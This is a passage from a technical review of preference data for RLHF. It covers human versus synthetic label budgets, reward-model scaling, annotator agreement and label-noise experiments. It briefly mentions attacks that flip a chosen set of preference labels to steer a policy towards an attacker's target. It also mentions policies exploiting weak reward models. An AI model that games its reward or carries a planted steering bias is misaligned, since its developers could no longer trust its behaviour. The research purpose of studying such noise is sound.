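In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated the current price at $1.30 and studied what a fixed budget buys. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarizing Reddit posts. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

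For summarization, the human data came from Stiennon's dataset. For helpfulness there were three sources:

- Bai's dataset.
- HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistant replies under written guidelines.
- SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments.

Each task also had one synthetic dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations or posts and two candidate answers for each. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged every pair 32 times, and its majority verdict became the label. The synthetic data cost 1.0 cent per example for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization. A budget of $100 bought 76 human examples, 9,800 synthetic conversations or 5,200 synthetic summaries. Both kinds of data had budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and human data also had a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 examples.

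Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score r with

β × log(output's probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant. The policy thus lowers its loss by making preferred answers likelier relative to rejected ones. To measure the result, an LLM judge compared the trained model's answers to 2,048 held-out prompts with the preferred answers in the human datasets. The share that the model won is its win rate.

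Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 tier. Over the same interval, the share of Olmo's answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained win rates at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarization, human data also improved results only at larger budgets, and they stayed below those from synthetic data. Llama reached 0.59 with human data and 0.72 with synthetic data.

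Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and a small number of human examples made it worse:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damages a model's existing skill, and that improving on that skill takes more data. Olmo and Llama started near zero on this task, so they had little skill to damage. But the imitation stage came first and used the same examples, so the damage may come from copying the summaries rather than from the preference labels.

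Mixing human and synthetic examples did not produce a higher average win rate than using the better of the two alone. The experimenters spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human examples and the rest on synthetic ones. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even the 99% split for helpfulness contained about 9,900 human examples and 12,700 synthetic ones. For Llama on summarization, every mixture scored between 0.52 and 0.56, lower than either source alone.

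### How far the budget comparison can be trusted

The experiment used DPO, without a reward model, so it did not directly measure reward-model accuracy. It may also understate the value of a small human dataset, because DPO learns only from the 769 comparisons, whereas a reward model trained on them could score any number of new outputs for the policy to learn from. Christiano's robots needed so few labels partly because a reward model trained on those labels could score a huge number of new movements.

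A more serious problem is that the human and synthetic datasets differ in who wrote the summaries, as well as in who chose the better one. Reddit users and language models from 2020 wrote the summaries in Stiennon's dataset, while a much newer model, already trained as an assistant, wrote the synthetic ones. Because training began with imitation, the quality of the writing mattered as well as the quality of the labels.

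This seems to have had a large effect. Synthetic summaries produced most of their benefit within the first $100, which bought 5,200 examples, while Qwen had only just returned to its starting point with 6,000 human examples. Synthetic data was therefore ahead at similar numbers of examples too, so price can't be the whole explanation. The mixtures are further evidence, since they contained enough synthetic data to do well by itself, and adding thousands of human examples lowered the score.

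The judge is another language model, gpt-oss-20b. To validate it, two of the paper's authors labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time (kappa 0.21), so matching their labels is a weak test of the judge. With only 50 comparisons, that 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Agreement with people also can't rule out a systematic bias. Dubois's GPT-4 labels, for example, agreed well with people but reversed the ranking of two training methods.

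The judge's instructions also require a summary to meet format and conciseness conditions before its content counts. Models trained on the human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, although most summaries in that dataset are under 48 tokens. Some of their low win rates may therefore come from not learning when to end a summary, which is a separate problem from not learning what people prefer.

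The $1.30 price comes from a 2022 project that cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations. Its crowdworkers mainly tried to provoke harmful answers from chatbots rather than compare answers, but the price is still plausible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, puts a comparison by three annotators at $2 to $5, or about $0.70 to $1.70 per judgment. It puts LLM labels at only ten times cheaper than human ones, while in Banerjee's experiment they are 67 to 127 times cheaper. Using a single price for every human dataset is also crude, because an average HelpSteer3 example is nearly six times as long as one of Bai's.

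The result for small budgets would hold even if the price of human examples were far off. At 13 cents each, 10,000 human examples would cost $1,300, still several times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data did well. According to the paper's abstract, human data needs a budget roughly 100 times larger to close the gap on helpfulness. But $13,000 is only about 33 to 65 times $200 to $400, and the helpfulness experiment had no tier between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well before 10,000 examples.

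The best-supported conclusion is that a few hundred human examples are too few to train a base model directly in this way. This held for all three models and both tasks, in two runs of each. For a developer with a small budget and a base model, synthetic data is the better purchase. The large differences between human datasets also appear to be real. Training on SHP left every model with a lower win rate than it had before training, even after the researchers restricted the dataset's topics and kept only pairs with a clear gap in score. The experiment doesn't establish that human judgments are worth less than AI judgments, because people and a language model never labeled the same pairs.

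### Reward-model accuracy in later datasets

Studies that do measure reward models show that the benefit of extra labels varies widely between datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each doubling of the number of labels raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source by 2.4% to 4.7%, well above Stiennon's figure. The larger models gained less than the smaller ones, presumably because they already had more of the information the labels provide.

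On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. SafeRLHF gave the best results on the safety questions at every dataset size, and 10,000 of its examples gave better results than 140,000 of Bai's. Careful annotation can also make up for a small number of labels. A model trained on the roughly 10,000 pairs in *HelpSteer2* (2024) led RewardBench in June 2024, with a score of 92.0%.

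Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, compared larger differences in size. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI, and on a large public collection called RLHFlow. They then tested them on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and on a set of harmlessness comparisons that GPT-4 labelled and people checked:

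| Training data | Comparisons | User votes, 7B model | User votes, 72B model | Harmlessness, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 72.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% | 62.9% |

With more than a hundred times as many comparisons, prediction of user votes improved by about 3 points, while accuracy on harmlessness fell by 10 points. The figures come from three different datasets, so they don't isolate the effect of size. But they fit Zhu's argument in the previous section that the content of the comparisons can matter more than their number.

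Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a very small model (125 million parameters) on different shares of the same human-labelled data. Its average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the data to 65.6% with four tenths, then fell to 64.9% with half. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, found that a reward model can learn from fewer pairs if it also has information about how strong each preference is. In simulations, they used the time each choice took, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference, and matched the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. They report that information about how strongly annotators agreed also made learning from text comparisons more efficient.

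Written criteria may further reduce the need for examples. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that receives a rubric with each comparison. The judge's performance improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. This is evidence about the quantity of training data, not about human labels in particular.

Some developers still collect many human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that company staff ranked three outputs for each of 150,000 examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reached 26 million pairs through human-guided AI labelling.

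Wang and colleagues also trained on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as preferred. Near the start of training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had, because it had mostly learned to favour length. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same when the longer answer had won and rose slowly when the shorter one had, roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. This helps explain why early gains take few labels and later ones take many. It also means that a reward model trained on few labels can have a respectable average accuracy and still be easy for a policy to exploit.

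On tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, the loss kept falling as the data grew. On questions with objectively correct answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, but the smallest model did not improve at all. On tests of subjective preference, including Chatbot Arena votes and HelpSteer2's expert labels, the loss soon levelled off or even rose at every model size. Wang and colleagues suspect that the StackExchange voters and the test annotators had different preferences. As training went on, the model relied less on length and formatting, which some of the test annotators rewarded. Adjusting for style showed that the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, but more data still brought no improvement.

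## Measurements of how often annotators agree, and why they differ

More labels can't settle a question that annotators disagree on. Researchers measure disagreement by giving the same outputs to several people and counting how often they make the same choice. When two people choose between a pair of chatbot replies or summaries, they usually agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

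Bai and colleagues' dataset has one of the lowest agreement figures, 63%. This figure measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, though Banerjee and colleagues cite it as agreement between annotators. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They also chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement, and let them decide what "helpful" meant.

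OpenAI worked more closely with its labellers and got higher agreement rates. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 95% on those they had discussed together. The higher agreement after discussion suggests that raters often overlook something, though discussion can also lead someone to abandon a reasonable view. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers a screening test and a chat room for questions, and these labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't explain OpenAI's higher rates.

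Labellers for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) picked the best of four texts. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared chatbot replies, and the researchers tested whether one overall question or separate questions about helpfulness and safety produced more consistent answers.

More recent datasets use graded scales. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared replies on a six-step scale. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. Their agreement was 0.890 by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.268 by the same measure for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons,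 each labelled by four annotators.

| Dataset | Task | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | Better of two chat replies | Raw, researcher with crowdworker | 63% |
| InstructGPT | Ranking several outputs | Raw, between labellers | 72.6% |
| Stiennon | Better of two summaries | Raw, between labellers | 72% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models* | Best of four summaries | Raw, between labellers | 46% |
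| *Safe RLHF* | Better of two replies, one overall question | Raw, between crowdworkers | 61.65% |
| MultiPref | Better of two replies, graded | Weighted kappa, all annotations | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Gap between two helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa, all annotations | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score for one reply | Weighted kappa, after filtering | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer3 | Better of two replies, graded | Weighted kappa, after filtering | 0.890 |

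### Why these figures do not form a ranking

The raw percentages aren't directly comparable because the rate of chance agreement differs. Two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when there are four summaries and 50% of the time when there are two options. After correction for chance, the 46% agreement among four summaries becomes 0.28, slightly above the 0.26 for Bai's 63%.

Filtering makes a much bigger difference to agreement. In *HelpSteer2*, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers clarified the guidelines, added human reviews, kept only the three most similar scores for each reply and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples that still showed wide disagreement raised it to 0.791. By then, the developers had discarded about half of all annotations. The clearer guidelines probably improved the labels,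 but deleting scores that disagree raises kappa even if the labels don't improve.

If five people each flip a coin to choose between two replies, at least three of them will choose the same one. Keeping only the three choices that agree most would therefore give perfect agreement on labels that contain no information. HelpSteer3 applied the same rule to three to five annotations on a six-step scale, so the effect there is milder, but the rule can still hide disagreement. For example, if five annotators mark −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2, where negative numbers favour the first reply, the rule drops the two negative marks and records a clear preference for the second reply.

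Outsiders can't reverse the filtering. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) points out that the public files contain only the annotations that were kept. Later checks have the same limitation. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3 by comparing each annotator's choice with those of the others. Agreement was 100% when the others had moderate or strong preferences, but the audit covered only cases in which the others agreed on which response was better.

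People also use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting expert judgments of aesthetic quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Two such experts could rank every item identically and still give most items different scores. The experts' rankings were more alike when they chose between two items instead. A detailed rubric doesn't remove the problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained Korean annotators with a rubric and a model answer gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time.

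HelpSteer3's labels may well be better than the older ones. Reward models trained on them scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier models on two demanding tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This gain is better evidence of label quality than the kappa of 0.890, although the earlier models also differed in other ways.

### What annotators disagree about

To study why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that the HelpSteer2 developers had filtered out. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it.

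The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and worked out ten categories of disagreement in four classes. A pair could belong to several categories:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
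| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements they examined. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotator error.

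The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. Its "errors" are errors in the replies, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others. It has no category for an annotator who misread a reply or clicked the wrong button, because the text can't reveal such mistakes. If one reply is much longer than the other, a researcher can always cite length as the reason for the disagreement. When three of the researchers independently categorized 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). The study is good evidence that reasonable grounds for disagreement are common, but it can't show how often those grounds caused the disagreement.

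### How reward models treat divided cases

When annotators disagree about which of two replies is better, a reward model should ideally give the replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that they did not. In one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores, the average gap between two replies' scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better reply and 0.86 points when most called it a tie. When each reply had an annotator who clearly preferred it, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

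Training on every individual label instead of the aggregate shrank the gaps for agreed and divided pairs alike. The researchers also tested whether a small gap could indicate that annotators disagreed. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair, the gaps from the Bradley–Terry models they trained would correctly identify the divided one 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

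A reward model that predicts an average and a spread for each reply did better. It learns from the share of annotators who chose each grade, so a wide spread means that people are likely to disagree about the reply. This model picked out the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with the same pairwise accuracy as an ordinary model. These rates are still too low to identify individual disputes reliably.

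An LLM judge had the same problem. It named a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs on which people were strongly divided, about as often as in those on which they agreed (73%). When one reply complied with a contested request and the other refused, it chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who trained an agent with this judge would therefore be taking a side in the dispute, perhaps without knowing it.

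### Mistakes, ambiguous requests and differences in values

A mistake is a label that the annotator would take back after a second look. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from 75 countries. A chatbot had only repeated the user's prompt. One annotator rated this reply 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another, probably after careless reading.

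Careful annotators can disagree when a request is ambiguous. One user in HelpSteer2 wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One reply described the server's strengths, and the other imitated its command prompt. Both interpretations are reasonable, and one more sentence from the user would have made clear which was intended.

Some disagreements come from differences in values, which clarification would not settle. In one example from MultiPref, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply said that physical discipline is never acceptable, while the other listed some methods. Two annotators can fully understand the question and both replies and still disagree about which reply is better, because they disagree about how people should treat animals.

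### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers usually treat disagreement as noise. They collect several labels, take the majority and discard the rest. This makes sense if each comparison has a right answer that annotators sometimes miss. If annotators also make mistakes independently and equally often, 73% agreement means each is wrong about 16% of the time.

Annotators would also agree 73% of the time if nobody made mistakes and, on every question, 84% of people preferred one output and 16% the other. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. A majority vote removes errors if the cause is mistakes, but it discards the minority's preferences if people want different things.

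*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping disagreement between annotators. For example, Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A reward model with a single target would favour one answer and suppress the other. In the study, three Malaysians judged three replies to each of 107 prompts and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies had majority support.

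The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct local perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The evidence for distinct local perspectives therefore has to come from the reasons that participants wrote down.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose deciding by the type of task:

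- If the answer is directly observable, such as how often a name occurs in a document, disagreement means that somebody made a mistake, and developers should correct it.
- If guidelines can define the categories but some items are truly unclear, such as a blurry photograph, some disagreement is reasonable and worth recording.
- If annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience, as when judging whether language is sexist, there is no single correct label, and developers should keep the full range of answers.

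Even for subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll recommend first removing ordinary errors through practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot study. If clearer instructions resolve a disagreement in the pilot, it was noise. They also recommend recruiting annotators who resemble the eventual users, because the answers depend on who is asked.

Kraus and Kroll's scheme sorts whole tasks, but a single chat comparison can involve a false statement, an unclear request and a difference in taste at once. The scheme also leaves open how to handle the disagreement. In their case study, 80 people judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 (a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters). Kraus and Kroll then averaged the answers and chose the stricter of two content filters for everyone.

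Asking the same person twice gives more direct evidence, since someone with a settled view should give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 100 annotators who had rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In PRISM, one annotator scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. That person probably had no real preference that a majority vote could represent.

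When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Some of this difference may be an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers didn't test whether the filtered labels produce a better reward model. Repeating questions doesn't reveal a misunderstanding that an annotator holds consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent and still disagree.

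### Measured causes of annotator error

Simple checks can catch the worst cases of haste. *RoFT* (2020), a study of whether people can recognize machine-written text, included questions that told crowdworkers which answer to select, and about 25% of the crowdworkers failed. In Kraus and Kroll's survey, 6 of 86 participants (7%) failed a similar check, so the rate varies a great deal with the task and the people recruited. Kraus and Kroll warn that fatigue increases errors in long or complex tasks, but they don't measure the effect.

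Lack of expertise has a clearer effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowdworkers and language models with panels of three human coders on text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. The crowdworkers' agreement with the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.199, and the language models' averaged 0.329. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated chatbot replies. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.583 with the human average. The researchers reviewed cases where the model and the workers disagreed and mostly sided with the model. They suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge or time.

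Experts don't always resolve disagreements among annotators. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites work by Gordon and colleagues in which experts introduced new disagreements that reflected their professional perspectives.

Unclear instructions are among the easiest causes of disagreement to fix. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was 61.65% when crowdworkers answered a single overall question, but 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. With one question, each worker had to decide how much safety should count against helpfulness. Researchers who spot-checked the labels also approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Bai and colleagues confused workers by asking them to provoke harmful replies and also to pick the less harmful reply each time, and workers often picked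 the wrong one.

Stricter rules can lead annotators to agree on labels that make little sense. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose coders agreed closely because the definitions were very detailed. Those definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

Annotators tend to prefer longer outputs, but this isn't always a bias, because longer text can include important content that shorter text leaves out. Stiennon's labellers rated summaries of news articles on a scale from 1 to 7. Reference summaries taken from news sites scored 5.54, while the first three sentences of each article, which were about 50% longer, scored 6.23. Adjusting for length lowered the score for the first three sentences to 5.68, which removed four fifths of their advantage. However,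 the researchers also examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the longer text, and found that 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point.

Better guidelines may make annotators less likely to favor long replies. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer dataset to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, although the replies also came from better models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons mentioned style. However, Zhang and colleagues judged verbosity to be a factor in 44% of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs. Those pairs are not typical of the dataset, but length may also influence annotators without their noticing or admitting it.

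Annotators who don't check facts can miss false statements made in a confident tone. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The resulting reward model had a similar weakness. The researchers tested it with two replies they had written to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested Google. In the other, it confidently explained that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes (the real numbers are 538 and 270). The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. Because the researchers wrote both replies, the pair was unlike the model's training data, and the example doesn't show how often such failures occur.

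Finally, annotators may ask a language model for the answer. HelpSteer3's developers took this risk seriously enough to ban such tools in their guidelines, which allowed web searches, but the ban doesn't show how many annotators complied. Agreement rates are a poor way to detect this cheating, because annotators who copy from the same model will agree with one another more often. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models also agreed with the human coders more than honest crowdworkers did, so a dataset's agreement rates could rise even as fewer of its labels reflect human judgment.

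### What a reward model learns from a 60/40 split

Take the two emails about moving a client meeting. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer draft A, which keeps the medical appointment private, and 40% always prefer draft B, because they think the client deserves an honest explanation. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which means a gap in scores of

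log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The reward model learns a weak preference for A, even though everyone in the example feels strongly. It would learn the same gap from annotators who barely cared and each chose A 60% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three annotators per comparison before training makes the preference look stronger, because the majority picks A about 65% of the time, but the share of annotators who prefer A stays the same.

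Training can then turn this weak preference into a nearly fixed habit. Best-of-N picks A whenever both drafts are available. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by exp(0.41/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model. If the agent wrote both drafts equally often at first, it will send A 98% of the time when τ is 0.1 and 60% of the time when τ is 1. How often the agent acts as the minority would like therefore depends on τ, which developers usually choose for a different purpose, to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model.

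## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in an ordinary preference dataset are mistakes. To study mistakes, experimenters treat a dataset's labels as correct and swap the preferred and rejected outputs in a known share of the comparisons. They then train on the corrupted labels and usually test on uncorrupted ones.

Simple arithmetic predicts the effect of random flips. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer draft A of the email to the client. If a label for A counts as +1 and a label for B as −1, the average label is 0.2. Flipping a random share ρ of the labels shrinks this average to 0.2 × (1 − 2ρ), but individual labels still scatter around it about as widely as before. Averaging n labels reduces the scatter only in proportion to 1/√n, so the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels to see the weaker signal equally clearly:

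| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The first ten points of noise are cheap, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples the bill. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a matching guarantee for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. Its error is at most a constant times

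1/(1 − 2ρ) × √(number of parameters / number of labels)

Keeping this bound fixed as ρ rises takes the same number of extra labels as in the table. The proof assumes a simple form of policy and good coverage, and it gives only an upper limit on the error.

### Random flips and systematic errors

Flipping labels at random, at a rate below 50%, weakens a reward model's preferences but doesn't reverse them. If the true gap between two drafts' scores is 1, people prefer the better draft 73% of the time. With a 25% flip rate, 62% of the labels favour it, and the best-fitting gap is 0.47. A true gap of 3 shrinks to 0.98. The better draft still scores higher in both cases, and more labels make that ranking more certain.

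Systematic errors don't average out as more labels are added. Suppose annotators always pick the longer draft, and the longer draft is worse in 10% of comparisons. The overall flip rate is only 10%, but every label is wrong where the shorter draft is better. Another 100,000 labels like these would only reinforce the reward model's bias towards longer drafts. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that flip a small, carefully chosen set of labels to steer the policy towards a target.

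### How much accuracy random flips cost

Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. They report that accuracy was unaffected until the flip rate reached 30% to 40%. However, their figures show that at 30%, the model kept between 89% and 95% of its peak accuracy in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model, and 79% and 85% in the other two. These percentages understate the damage because guessing gets 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

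As the flip rate rose, the probability that the reward models gave to the preferred output drifted towards 0.5, even where accuracy held up. Shen and colleagues interpret this as growing uncertainty rather than reversed rankings. Lower confidence is expected, because with 30% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference shows up in only 70% of the labels, so a well-fitted model should never be more than 70% sure. For UltraFeedback, the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the flips brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, cutting the average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086.

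Confidence collapsed fastest for Bai's dataset and for the Chatbot Arena votes. Shen and colleagues suggest that Bai's labels were noisier to begin with. Experimenters flip labels that already contain errors, so the two shrinkage factors multiply. Bai's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If random errors, equally common in both groups, caused all the disagreement, about 24% of the labels would already be wrong. Flipping 30% at random would then raise the share of wrong labels to about 40%, where compensating for the noise takes far more labels.

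Later experiments also show a slow decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded labels, the average RewardBench score fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the labels were random. If labels have only two values, making half of them random flips about 25% of them, because a random label is right half the time.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, provide a rough test of the arithmetic. They trained ordinary reward models, as a baseline for a new method, on two amounts of data with and without 25% label noise. These are the accuracies on held-out comparisons, for two versions of Google's small Gemma model:

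| Training data | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, 25% noise | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| 40,000 comparisons, no added noise | 68.8% | 74.5% |
| 400,000 comparisons, 25% noise | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| 400,000 comparisons, no added noise | 72.1% | 76.6% |

At a 25% flip rate, 400,000 labels should be about as useful as 100,000 clean ones. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the data, this predicts accuracies of 70.1% and 75.3%. The actual results were 0.6 and 0.8 points lower, so the rule's estimate of the effect is roughly right here but slightly optimistic. For these models, using ten times as many labels, but noisy ones, gave little or no improvement over the smaller clean set.

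### From noisy labels to a worse policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how label noise affects the trained policy. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to produce the gold labels, then trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on corrupted versions of those labels. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversation. They measured how often the trained policy's output scored higher than the starting model's under the gold reward model.

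Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy slightly at 45%, but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The abstract's figure of a 30-point drop for ten points of noise therefore applies only at flip rates above 40%, a condition that later papers sometimes omit. A stronger KL penalty didn't protect the policy, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) harmed it significantly.

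In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied noise in a separate reward model by repeating the earlier simulation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with 25% of the labels flipped in some runs. They also trained ensembles of five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. An ensemble's score can be the lowest of the five scores, or their average minus a penalty when the five disagree.

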